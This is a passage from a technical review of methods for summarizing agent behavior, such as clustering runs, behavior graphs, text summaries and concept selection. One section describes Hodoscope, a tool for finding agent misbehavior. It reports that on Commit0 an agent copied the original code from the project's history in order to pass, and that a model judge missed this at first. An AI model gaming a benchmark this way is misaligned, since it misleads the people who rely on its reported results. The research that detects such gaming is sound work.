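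There may also be more than one correct grouping. If one run turns left at a fork, another turns right and a third never reaches the fork, the third can be grouped with either. Hu and colleagues prove that sorting runs into a given number of consistent policies is NP-complete.

Their criterion does not suit the delivery robot if its policy is deterministic and the parcel's address determines its route. The robot's two routines never conflict in the same state, so one policy explains both, and by this criterion they belong in one cluster. Finding a single agent's strategies requires comparing its routes. Grouping by policy is more useful when several agents, or several versions of one agent, may have produced the recordings.

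### Dividing an agent's training into periods

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, group runs by when they happened during training. They choose abstract states that make differences between periods as visible as possible, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(Σᵢ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σᵢ ρᵢH(Jᵢ)

Jᵢ lists how often each move between abstract states occurs in period i, ρᵢ is the period's weight, and H is entropy. The divergence is zero if the agent behaves identically in every period, and it grows as it becomes easier to tell which period a single move came from.

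The algorithm starts with one abstract state and repeatedly makes the cut (for example, "height above 3") that raises the divergence most. It stops when no cut raises the divergence by more than a fixed penalty. It then divides the training history into time windows in the same way.

For an agent learning a maze over 750 runs, this produced 12 abstract states and 10 windows. Two of the first three cuts fell exactly where the maze has walls, although the algorithm had no information about walls. In LunarLander, the agent acted at random for 250 runs and then learned for 250. All the boundaries between windows fell in the learning phase, as they should, since the agent's policy changed only then.

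Each window gets its own graph and a prototype, the recorded run that best fits the window's transition probabilities. The reader sees both the pooled behavior and a concrete example. But the windows separate strategies only if the strategies occur at different times. If the delivery robot alternated between its two routines throughout training, both would appear in every window, and each graph would again show four routes.

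### Graphs that remember the path

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) shows the different strategies of robot arms separately in a single diagram. The method embeds every moment of a run with the robot's own network, averages the embeddings over short time windows as the SAMDP did, and clusters the averages with K-means. Each run becomes a sequence of behaviors that ends in success or failure.

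The sequences can form an ordinary graph or a prefix tree, in which each node stands for the whole path so far. The tree has separate nodes for the hall after the north corridor and the hall after the south corridor, so the delivery robot's two real routes get 50% each and the false routes disappear. But branches never rejoin, as in the separate graphs for robot teams, so the tree grows with the number of different paths.

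In a user study, 18 people examined 60 runs of each of three tasks and chose which new demonstrations to collect for training. They rated their effort at 38 out of 100 with the graphs and 61 with videos. For the last task they could choose either format, and 16 chose the graph. Their decisions were about equally good with both formats. That is limited evidence that the graphs lose nothing important, because in one task no choice of demonstrations made a significant difference.

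The clusters matched the robots' subtasks poorly. The best setting scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure of correctly found segments, where a subtask boundary was any point at which the gripper opened or closed. That is a crude definition of a subtask, though. People could also click on any node to watch the runs behind it.

By default, the program removes branches that fewer than 2% of runs follow. One run in 60 is 1.7%, so the tree would omit a path to failure that occurred only once in the study's recordings.

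### Behavior that occurs in 1% of runs

If a behavior occurs independently in 1% of runs, the chance that it is absent from 100 recorded runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Recording it at least once with 95% probability takes 299 runs. Recording it at least five times, enough to form a small cluster, takes about 900 runs at the same probability.

Clustering can hide a rare behavior even when it was recorded. Suppose K-means divides 1,000 runs on a line into two clusters. The 990 ordinary runs are spread evenly over a stretch of length 1, and the ten rare ones lie together at a point outside it. Splitting the ordinary runs in half reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centers so much that the rare runs get their own cluster only if they are more than about 2.8 from the middle of the ordinary ones. Otherwise they join the nearer half and barely move its center.

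Bewley and colleagues' method has a similar threshold when it compares two agents. If one agent spends 1% of its steps on something the other never does, separating those steps raises the divergence by at most 0.005 bits. Their experiments used a penalty of 0.05 for each extra abstract state, so the algorithm would not separate the steps unless they made up at least a tenth of the agent's total.

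Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN form clusters only where points are close together, and label the rest noise. With a minimum cluster size of five, a behavior recorded four times is too rare to form a cluster, so it is labeled noise. It is therefore sensible to read the noise points, but there may be too many of them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applied HDBSCAN to sentences from agents' reasoning, and it labeled 77.1% of them noise.

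Hierarchical clustering can keep a single unusual run in its own cluster, but the list of clusters gets longer. *Learning from the Test* (2026) combines it with dynamic time warping to group runs from starting states that trigger failures. The method produced three or four patterns in Mountain Car but hundreds in Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, even at the coarsest of three settings.

Starting from states known to cause trouble is a form of targeted sampling, which makes rare behavior common in the recording. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) instead steers the sampling of a robot's motions toward unusual ones. In an insertion task, the robot usually approaches directly, but the sampler found a pattern of trying, failing and trying again. Targeted sampling shows that a behavior is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires correcting for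 the sampling. If a starting state is ten times as common in the sample as in normal use, its runs should count a tenth as much.

### Transcripts of language-model agents

An agent based on a language model leaves a transcript of text and tool calls, which another model can summarize before clustering. *TraceDance* (2026) does this for 20,000 sessions of two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A model writes one short phrase for each session's subject and another for its type of task. K-means sorts each set of phrases into 20 clusters, and a stronger model names the clusters and checks that they are coherent. The clusters describe what the agents worked on more than how they behaved. Each cluster contains 1,000 sessions on average, so a type of task that occurred 20 times would probably not get its own cluster.

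*Gym-Anything* (2026) allows a run to show several patterns instead of assigning it to one group. A model summarizes every run and then looks for recurring patterns in shuffled batches of summaries. Agents switched from the graphical interface to another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These figures don't show whether switching caused failures or the agents switched because they were already stuck.

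*GraphACM* (2026) merges several attempts at one task into a graph whose nodes combine the state of the environment with what the agent has learned so far. In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026), each node is the full list of tool calls up to that point, so the graph is a prefix tree. If two runs make the same calls in a different order and end up with the same information, only the graph in *GraphACM* can bring them back to the same node.

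Few of these projects compare their clusters with independent labels, but *The belief-action gap in language model agents* does. It uses K-means to group sentences into 12 clusters by a model's internal activations, then compares the clusters of 20,366 sentences with separate labels for each sentence's function in the reasoning. The normalized mutual information is only 0.131, so the paper refers to the clusters by number and doesn't assign them meanings.

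The strongest results come from Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, who look for misbehavior that nobody has yet described. They split transcripts into single actions, because a suspicious step can be a tiny part of a long run. A model summarizes what each action does and why, leaving out details of the particular task. The program embeds the summaries, places them on a t-SNE map and computes, at each point p,

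Δ(p) = density of one group − average density of the other groups

A group can be one of several models or one version of a task. A person then reads examples from regions where the difference is large.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, one cluster was far more common for MiniMax-M2.5 than for other models. In these runs, the agent searched the project's history and copied the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost more than 12 points. This drop confirms the finding without relying on the map or anyone's interpretation of the cluster.

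Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehavior, as defined by strict rules. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| by difference between groups | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| by density within one group | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN outliers first | 4 | 20 | 87 |
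| random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The third row ranks actions by how poorly they fit the other groups' clusters. On SWE-bench, this ranking did worse than reading actions at random, even though the researchers had used the answers to choose the best cluster size. Outliers include all kinds of unusual actions, while the misbehavior formed a compact cluster of its own. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where misbehavior was 1.1% of actions. On the other two benchmarks, density within one group was almost enough to find the misbehavior.

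These behaviors were rare among actions but frequent enough to form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues warn that a behavior that appears in only one run may not form a cluster, and that comparing groups loses its advantage when all of them misbehave equally often. A model judge that reads each action separately does not depend on frequency, but it has to recognize the problem. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the solution in a project's history, the model classified this as a routine step until they gave it a report describing the exploit.

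## Summaries written as text (2023 to 2026)

Written summaries of language-model agents' transcripts were mostly a step toward clusters. Three recent methods for agents that play games or control machines instead produce text as the final output, in place of a graph. CAPS had already labeled the nodes of its graph with sentences, but readers still had to follow the edges.

A text summary such as "the agent usually avoids obstacles" can sound right even if nobody counted how often the agent avoided them. Graphs don't have this risk, because an edge label such as 25% comes from a count, even if the states are poorly grouped.

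### Selecting sentences from a recording

Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *CODEX*, describe each moment of a run in short sentences and then keep a few of them:

1. Fill in templates at every step. Some sentences describe the state, such as "The door is closed", and others report an event, such as "The player picks up the key".
2. Turn each sentence into a vector with a small language model trained to recognize paraphrases.
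3. Reduce the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a mapping method similar to t-SNE, and cluster them with HDBSCAN.
4. Choose a typical sentence from each cluster, and add any sentence in the cluster whose similarity to it is below 0.6.
5. List the chosen sentences in order of time.

They tried this on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one run, the agent had to pick up a key and open a door to reach its goal. The run produced 145 sentences in nine clusters, and the summary kept 11 of those sentences. It mentions the key, the open door and the arrival at the goal. The sentence about the arrival was not typical of its cluster and was included only because of the 0.6 rule.

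Every sentence in the summary comes from the recording, so none of its events are invented. But the summary can lose the connection between two facts. The shuttle robot's recording would contain "The robot is carrying a parcel" and "The robot moves left" as separate sentences, probably in different clusters. The summary could include both without showing that the robot moves left because it is carrying a parcel. Each summary also covers a single run, so it doesn't show how often anything happens.

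The agents in these tests had a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action. The same templates can therefore describe a predicted run, such as one that starts with an action the agent didn't take. Those sentences describe a prediction, which may be wrong.

In StarCraft II, the sentences included step numbers and a random ID number for each unit. One run produced 530 sentences, 12 clusters and a 15-line summary. Most of the lines are about a specific marine moving closer to or farther from a specific shard. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 20 to 10 added lines about marines forming groups, which HDBSCAN had treated as noise.

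Early and late instances of the same movement in the run ended up in different clusters. Mathes and colleagues welcome this because the summary then covers both halves of the run. But it is a drawback when describing an agent's habits, because a summary should merge repeated behavior.

### What the cluster scores measure

Mathes and colleagues scored the clusters from 100 MiniGrid runs in two ways. The first is the silhouette coefficient,

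s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a sentence's average distance to the others in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The second is the average cosine similarity between the sentences and the center of their cluster. With the chosen language model, the scores were 0.902 and 0.964, out of a maximum of 1.

High scores mean that the sentences within a cluster have similar wording and differ from those in other clusters. The templates make this easy. If the goal stays in one place, the sentence giving its position is the same at every step and so has the same vector. A cluster of these sentences has a = 0 and a silhouette of 1. Sorting the sentences by template, without a language model, might score just as well.

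Neither score depends on whether the summary is informative. Mathes and colleagues judged informativeness by reading the summaries themselves, and did not run a user study or fidelity test.

They also clustered the world model's internal states, which don't depend on the templates. In the same MiniGrid run, 24 states formed three clusters, with boundaries where the agent picked up the key and where the door opened. In StarCraft II, HDBSCAN labeled every state in every run as noise. The sentences from the StarCraft II run described above still had a silhouette score of 0.605, so sentences can form clusters even when the agent's internal states don't.

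### Turning text into rules that can act

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, test their textual explanations by converting them into rules and using the rules to choose actions. They start from Hayes and Shah's question-answering method, which produces no explanation when an action occurs with every combination of predicates. This happened in both Cartpole and Mountain Car when each feature had two levels.

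A person asks a question such as "When will you move right?" A language model translates it into a database query, which retrieves the matching records. The program then writes the answer:

1. Divide each feature into levels, such as low, medium and high. By default, the boundaries come from a small decision tree that predicts the agent's action from that feature alone.
2. Cluster the records with K-means.
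3. In each cluster, keep the most common combinations of levels until they cover a set share θ of the records. Terra and colleagues settled on 70%.
4. Describe the cluster by the features that have the same level in every combination kept, and join the clusters' descriptions with "or".

For the shuttle robot, the answer is again "when empty" if the four matching states form one cluster.

Because of the third step, up to 30% of a cluster's records may contradict its description. Suppose a fault made the robot move right while carrying a parcel, and this accounted for 5% of its moves to the right. Unless K-means gave those records their own cluster, the answer would still be "when empty". The person asking often needs to know about rare behavior, but Terra and colleagues consider infrequent combinations most likely to be outliers, because including all of them lowered the average F1 score,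 a measure of fidelity, from 54.4 to 42.6.

The program turns the text into rules by giving each condition a weight equal to the share of matching records in which the agent took the corresponding action. In a new state, it adds up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one.

Terra and colleagues also count the conditions that appear under more than one action, which is an easy way to find missing information. If the shuttle robot's explanations had one condition per cell and no flag, cells 2, 3 and 4 would appear under both "left" and "right". From the count of three, a reader could tell that the cell alone doesn't determine the action.

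### How well the rules matched the agents

On average over four tasks, raising the number of levels from two to five increased the share of correctly predicted actions from 74.7% to 80.2%. The number of conditions shared between actions fell from 2.9 to 0.8, while the total number of conditions rose from 14.8 to 20.3.

The overall share of actions predicted correctly can hide errors on rare actions. In Mountain Car, the rules with two levels predicted 87.9% of the agent's actions, but accuracy averaged 62.7% when calculated separately for each action, probably because the rules missed most cases of an action the agent seldom took. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%.

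Rules with good fidelity could still perform poorly. In a Cartpole test, the rules matched 73.2% of the agent's actions but kept the pole up for only 17.4% of the longest time recorded for that task. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes in critical states can decide the outcome.

Their industrial test used a simulated mobile-phone network, in which agents tilt the antennas to improve coverage and signal quality.

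| Source of the actions | Actions matched | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Clusters, two levels, adjusted to reduce shared conditions | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Clusters, six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| Clusters, six levels, adjusted to raise F1 | 80.2% | 10.10 |

As with the LunarLander models, higher fidelity did not lead to higher reward. The two sets of rules that matched the agent best received the lowest reward, but the differences in reward are hard to judge without the score of a network whose antennas never move.

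The fidelity scores are probably somewhat too high for new situations, because Terra and colleagues computed them on the same recordings that produced the text. The scores also depend on the weights and the nearest-condition rule, which a reader would not apply. In their sample answer, "19.31%" follows one condition for tilting an antenna up. A reader can't tell whether the condition accounts for 19.31% of upward tilts or whether the agent tilts up in 19.31% of the cases that meet it.

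Testing the rules also can't show whether the language model misunderstood a question. If the model writes the wrong database query, the person gets an accurate answer to a different question.

### Letting a language model write the summary

Terra and colleagues tried three language models for writing the text itself, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in describing the rest. They went back to templates. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, give the language model the whole job:

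1. Run the agent, 50 times for each MiniGrid agent, and use fixed rules to describe every observation and action in words.
2. Put these descriptions into a prompt with the rules of the task and instructions on what to look for. If they are too long, summarize parts of the recording first and then summarize the summaries.
3. Have the model, gpt-4-turbo, write several candidate summaries.
4. Turn the candidates into vectors, rank them by distance from their average, and select the one in the middle of the ranking.

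The last step, selecting a typical summary, is a compromise. An earlier account of the method, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), explains that summaries near the average tend to be general, while those far from it contain details specific to particular situations. This selection may remove an error that appears in only one candidate, but it can't remove one that most of them share.

According to the summaries, an agent that sees only a 3 × 3 area moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns, following the wall on its right, while an agent that acts at random has no clear strategy. The model must therefore have used the recordings and not only the description of the task.

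A complete summary printed in the 2025 account shows how errors get in. It describes an agent that looks for a key and unlocks a door, and at least three of its statements are doubtful:

- It refers to 70 episodes, but the recording had 50. The prompt mentions 70 as the maximum number of steps.
- It finds no evidence of the agent getting stuck. Over 500 test runs, however, the agent failed to open the door 7% of the time. A typical set of 50 runs would include three or four failures, and only about 3% of such sets would include none.
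- It concludes that the agent can see only a short distance. By the researchers' own description, this agent saw every cell in front of it.

The third error may come from the prompt, which includes an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a note that the agent may see only part of the grid. The summary of the short-sighted agent contains nearly the same statement, so it doesn't distinguish the two agents. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a leading question could still produce an unsupported answer.

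### Checking the claims with experts

To test the summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who research reinforcement learning to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries. The students followed nearly the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting a partial match as half a match.

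On average, the model's summaries covered 84.0% of the experts' claims, and the experts supported 83.9% of the model's claims. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path. The summaries for four of the eight agents scored below 80% on at least one of the two measures, although Admoni and colleagues describe both scores as consistently above 80%.

This check is better at finding errors visible in a video than false claims about frequency. An expert who has watched an agent for two minutes can't tell whether it "usually" does something over 50 runs. The experts also judged claims they hadn't made themselves by reading them and saying whether they agreed, which makes it easy to accept a plausible sentence. All three experts who scored the summary with the doubtful statements about failures and eyesight gave it 86.4%.

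Admoni and colleagues also compare claims with performance figures, but some of the figures are weak evidence for the claims. For example, they check the claim that an agent turns toward the nearest key or door against the agent's 93% success rate. An agent could succeed just as often by searching the rooms in a fixed order. A direct test would be to count how often the agent turned toward the nearest key or door when it could see one.

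Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, acknowledges that the more abstract and fluent an explanation is, the harder it is to judge whether it is faithful. Her related work measures whether a language model's explanation of its own answer emphasizes the features that influenced the answer. Researchers could test policy summaries in a similar way by changing a feature that the summary describes as important and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

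### Written summaries against example clips

Admoni and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison so far between a pooled text summary and example clips. The text summary drew on 50 runs. The clips showed 20 moments from 300 runs, selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that favors variety as well as importance.

In the first task, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated a written summary and a clip summary of it. The text scored higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants chose it as the better format for understanding the agent's overall behavior.

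The order of events may have favored the text, because people had just watched full runs of the agent and more video could add little. On one of the eight scales, they rated whether the summary gave insights that were not apparent from the first video.

The second task tested what people had learned. Each person saw only one kind of summary and had to pick the agent it described from three 20-second videos. They did this for three agents, and both groups did better than chance. The differences between text and clips were not significant for any of the agents:

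| Agent to identify | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 |

If the odds ratios compare text with clips, as seems likely, people given text did slightly worse on the first two agents and slightly better on the third. With about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't show that the formats are equally good either.

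For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their choice but not significantly more accurate. This is consistent with the worry that fluent text persuades more than it informs. One participant, puzzled by an agent's odd turns, wrote approvingly that "The summary explains why." But the language model was given only the agent's observations and actions, so any reason in the summary was a guess.

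Participants matched a description to a video and didn't have to predict what an agent would do next, so the study can't show whether text or clips better help people predict an agent's behavior. Matching is an easier task than prediction, especially when one of the agents acts at random.

Earlier studies compared moving pictures with the team charts by Boggess and colleagues and with the behavior graphs by Bauer and colleagues, but they did not answer this question either.

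A better experiment would compare text, a graph and clips made from the same recordings by having people use them to predict the agent's actions in new situations, including a rare one. Some of the texts could include a sentence describing a pattern that isn't there, to test whether readers notice.

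## Learning the clusters or choosing the features automatically (2024 to 2026)

Whether a summary is text, a graph or clips, someone has to decide which states count as alike. The Atari SAMDPs mostly grouped states using a t-SNE map, and APGs and the surrogate graphs depended on hand-written features. Three recent methods try to automate the grouping. One trains the clusters together with the agent, another adds regions where a simple rule seems to earn too little reward, and the third picks the most useful features from a long list.

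### Clusters trained with the agent

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, add a clustering module to the agent's network. They first posted the work in 2024 as *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. At every step of the game, the network does the following:

1. It computes features from the screen, as usual.
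2. It maps these features to a point on a plane.
3. A vector quantizer finds the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of learned points. That entry is the state's cluster.
4. The network combines the cluster's code with the original features, and the policy chooses an action from both.

Training has to serve three aims at once: earning reward, keeping states with similar features close together on the plane, and keeping each state close to a codebook entry. The usual loss for a vector quantizer is

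‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

where z is a state's point, e is the nearest entry, and sg marks the part that a term treats as fixed. The first term moves the entry toward its states. The second moves the states toward the entry, and β sets its strength. Zhang and colleagues keep the code's influence on the policy small early in training and increase it later, so that unfinished clusters do not disturb learning.

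They tested the module on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Atari games reuse the same few scenes, so states can end up in one cluster just because their pixels match. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, t-SNE maps broke into fragments and changed when they used half as many states or another random seed. The learned map kept its clusters well separated.

Some of this stability follows from the design. A trained network puts a state at the same point however many other states are on the plot, while t-SNE recomputes the whole map for every sample. As with MOHBA's codes, the separation is weak evidence of distinct behaviors, because the training favors separation. The clusters found in the game Ninja are stronger evidence. One contains small jumps, another contains moments when the character touches a mushroom, and both recur across runs.

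Fifteen people rated whether the states in a cluster showed the same skill, whether those states matched the cluster's description, and whether the clusters helped them understand the agent's decisions. Average ratings ranged from about 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. These ratings don't show whether people could predict the agent's next move.

The agent scored about as well as an ordinary agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, and changing the number of clusters did not lower its scores. But the module changes the policy's input, so the clusters describe a different agent from the one that training would have produced without the module.

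### Regions with one simple rule each

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and approximates its policy with simple rules, each giving the action as a linear function of the state within one region. To define these regions, called Voronoi cells, the method places points called codewords among the states and assigns every state to the nearest one. It uses the critic, a network that learned to estimate action values during the agent's training, to help choose where to add cells.

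1. Record 100 runs of the trained agent. Start with one cell, whose codeword is the first recorded state.
2. Assign each recorded state to its nearest codeword, and fit each cell's linear function to the agent's actions there.
3. In each cell, take the states that are farther than a minimum distance from the codeword. Use the critic to estimate the value of the action that the cell's rule would choose in each, and keep the lowest-valued 50% to 80%, depending on the task.
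4. Group these states with K-means, and add the cluster centers as new codewords, up to a set limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the number of cells settles.

In a version of Mountain Car where the agent chooses how hard to push, one run produced just three cells. Here x is the car's position and v is its velocity.

| Cell | Force on the car |
|---|---|
| left slope | −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| valley | −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
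| right slope | 1 |

At the valley codeword (x = −0.573), the rule pushes a stationary car left with a force of about 0.51, but it pushes the car right if the car is already rolling right faster than about 0.013. A rule like this inside a node can show what determines the agent's choice of action. The CAPS graph of Mountain Car showed an agent alternating among three actions in the valley, but a reader couldn't tell what determined the choice.

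It would not correct the edges. In the run that Deproost and colleagues describe, the car goes from the valley to the left slope, back to the valley, and then up the right slope. Counting these moves gives the valley two exits, each with probability 1/2, so a graph of the three cells would predict that half of all runs reach the right slope without going to the left slope first.

The cells also depend on the units of measurement. The car's position varies by 1.8 but its velocity by only 0.14, so position mostly determines the distances, and the three cells lie side by side along the position axis. The minimum distance in this run was 0.3, so a difference in velocity alone could not have created a new cell. The same problem affected k-means with the shuttle robot's flag, and rescaling the variables would help here too.

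The next table gives averages over 20 repetitions. The random variant chooses its new codewords at random.

| Task | Return of original agent | Return, critic-driven | Cells | Return, random | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

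The critic-driven version needed far fewer cells for a similar return in the first three tasks. The minimum distance sets the level of detail. In SimpleGoal, where the agent crosses a square while avoiding a pit in the middle, a distance of 0.3 gave nine cells and 0.6 gave three. Adding cells doesn't always recover the lost reward. In BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, the critic-driven rules lost 28% of the agent's return, while the random variant lost 38% with three times as many cells.

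A patchwork this large is also hard to read. BipedalWalker has 24 state variables and four motors, so each cell has 100 coefficients, and 117 cells have 11,700. Deproost and colleagues plot the codewords on two variables at a time and take dense areas to be where the agent's behavior is complicated, such as near the ground in LunarLander. An area might also be dense because the recordings contain many states there, or because the codewords differ in variables that the plot leaves out.

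How much the critic contributes is uncertain. Step 3 ranks states by the value of the rule's action, not by how much worse that action is than the agent's own. Suppose both actions are worth 2 in one state, while in another the agent's action is worth 10 and the rule's is worth 5. The first state gets priority for a new cell, even though the rule already does as well as the agent there. The algorithm also has no threshold for when a rule is good enough, so it can keep dividing a cell unnecessarily until the distances become too small. The comparison with random codewords doesn't isolate the critic's effect, since choosing codewords at random presumably also removes the K-means centers. A variant that used K-means without the critic would be a better control.

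### Choosing concepts by their effect on action values

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) start with a bank of true-or-false predicates, which they call concepts. Each agent has a predictor that determines which concepts are true of the current screen and a policy that uses the results to choose an action. The authors want to choose k concepts from the bank so that the agent loses as little reward as possible, and they prove that this problem is NP-hard.

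They measure the difference between two states by the action whose value changes most:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest D between any two states with the same description. If Q is the optimal action value, the best policy that uses only the chosen concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in any state. This follows from Abel and colleagues' bound for merging states with similar action values.

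In one of the paper's examples, four states form a ring, and the agent can step left, step right or stay. It earns 1 for any action in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. If the only concept is "the state's number is even", states 1 and 3 are merged, as are 2 and 4. The merged states have identical action values, so ε is 0 and the agent loses nothing. With γ = 0.9, its average value is 9.5. The concept "divisible by 3" merges states 1, 2 and 4, although the agent should stay in state 1 and leave the other two. This lowers the average value to about 9.1. Here ε is 1.9, so the bound on the loss is 380, even though no state's value exceeds 10 and the largest actual loss is 0.9.

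Their algorithm, decision-relevant selection (DRS), samples states from recordings of a trained agent. It picks the k concepts that minimize the sum of D over all pairs of states with the same description. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the agent acts differently, although the program lowers this requirement if no set of concepts can meet it.

Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version of the algorithm finds the smallest possible ε for a given k. That version drops the 75% requirement and must separate pairs in order of their distance. They left the ordering rule out of their main experiments because it lowered performance, so the guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. A split with a smaller total can have a larger ε. Suppose that every action is worth 0 in five states, 1 in five others and 3 in one more. Separating the five states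 worth 1 leaves five pairs that differ by 3, a total of 15. Separating the single state worth 3 leaves 25 pairs that differ by 1, a total of 25. The algorithm would prefer the first split, although its ε is three times as large.

### What the selected concepts achieved

Raman and colleagues trained new policies on a quarter of each concept bank and compared DRS with three simpler ways of choosing. One picked concepts at random, another picked those that split the recorded states most evenly, and a greedy method picked those that best explained differences in action values. With perfect concept predictors, DRS earned more than the best alternative in four of five tasks:

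| Task | Advantage over best alternative |
|---|---|
| Cartpole | 159% |
| Glucose (simulated insulin dosing) | 44% |
| MiniGrid | 28% |
| Boxing | 5% |

It did poorly in Pong. The percentages refer to rewards rescaled from 0 to 100. For Glucose, the researchers chose the endpoints of the scale after seeing how the policies performed, so the 44% depends on where they set zero.

In MiniGrid, the algorithm kept 11 of 44 concepts, including on average three of the four that describe the direction the agent faces. Three are enough, because if none of them is true, the agent must be facing the fourth direction. The greedy method and the one based on even splits selected none of these four.

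In a test on bird photographs, DRS chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. The method based on even splits also chose those 112, even though it ignores decisions, so the test isn't evidence that choosing concepts by their effect on decisions works better.

When predictors make mistakes, a concept that should separate two states may fail to do so. If a predictor is right with probability δ, independently in each state, its predictions for the two states differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², which is 74.5% at 85% accuracy. With two such concepts, the probability that at least one separates the states is 93.5%, so some redundancy is worthwhile. A second version of the algorithm accounts for these errors. With imperfect predictors, both versions matched or beat the alternatives in all four tasks tested, including Pong.

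People still write the concept bank from which the method chooses. For Pong, the bank contains 228 thresholds on quantities such as the ball's position and speed. A good selection also doesn't guarantee a small graph. In 200,000 recorded steps of Pong, the full bank produced 1,951 different descriptions, each of which could become a node.

### Does one cluster mean one computation?

One of the three methods optimizes for compact clusters alongside reward, another for imitating the agent's actions guided by estimated value, and the third for separating states by action value. None of them checks where the states in a group lead. Suppose DRS could choose only one concept for the shuttle robot, either "carrying" or a threshold such as "in cell 3 or higher". Only "carrying" separates at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the robot acts differently; no cell threshold separates more than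 half. DRS would therefore choose "carrying" and produce the two-node graph, which has perfect fidelity but the wrong trip lengths.

The network can process two states in the same node differently, because the policy receives the original features along with the semantic cluster's code. An experimenter could test how much the code matters by changing it while keeping the features fixed.

Only the substitute applies one rule throughout a Voronoi cell. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Before any final squashing of its output, such a network applies the same linear function to all states that activate the same units. Grouping states by active units would therefore reflect how the network computes its output, but would usually produce far too many groups to read. Deproost and colleagues place their cells by distance and estimated value, so one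 cell can cover many of these groups.

Concept-based policies come closest to treating states with the same description alike. If the policy receives only true-or-false values, two states with the same description give it the same input, so it can't tell them apart. But in the tests with images, the predictors passed unrounded scores to the policy. Two states in which "the ball is moving left" is true could have scores of 0.2 and 5, and the policy could learn to act differently in them. Rounding the scores to true or false would prevent this, but it might reduce the reward.

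That policy is again a new agent, trained for reward on a restricted input. If the chosen concepts carry no information about a lamp, the new policy can't turn back in response to the lamp, so it can't show whether the original network did. The Voronoi rules describe the original network, but Deproost and colleagues judge them by return, which doesn't show whether the rules reproduce the network's habits.
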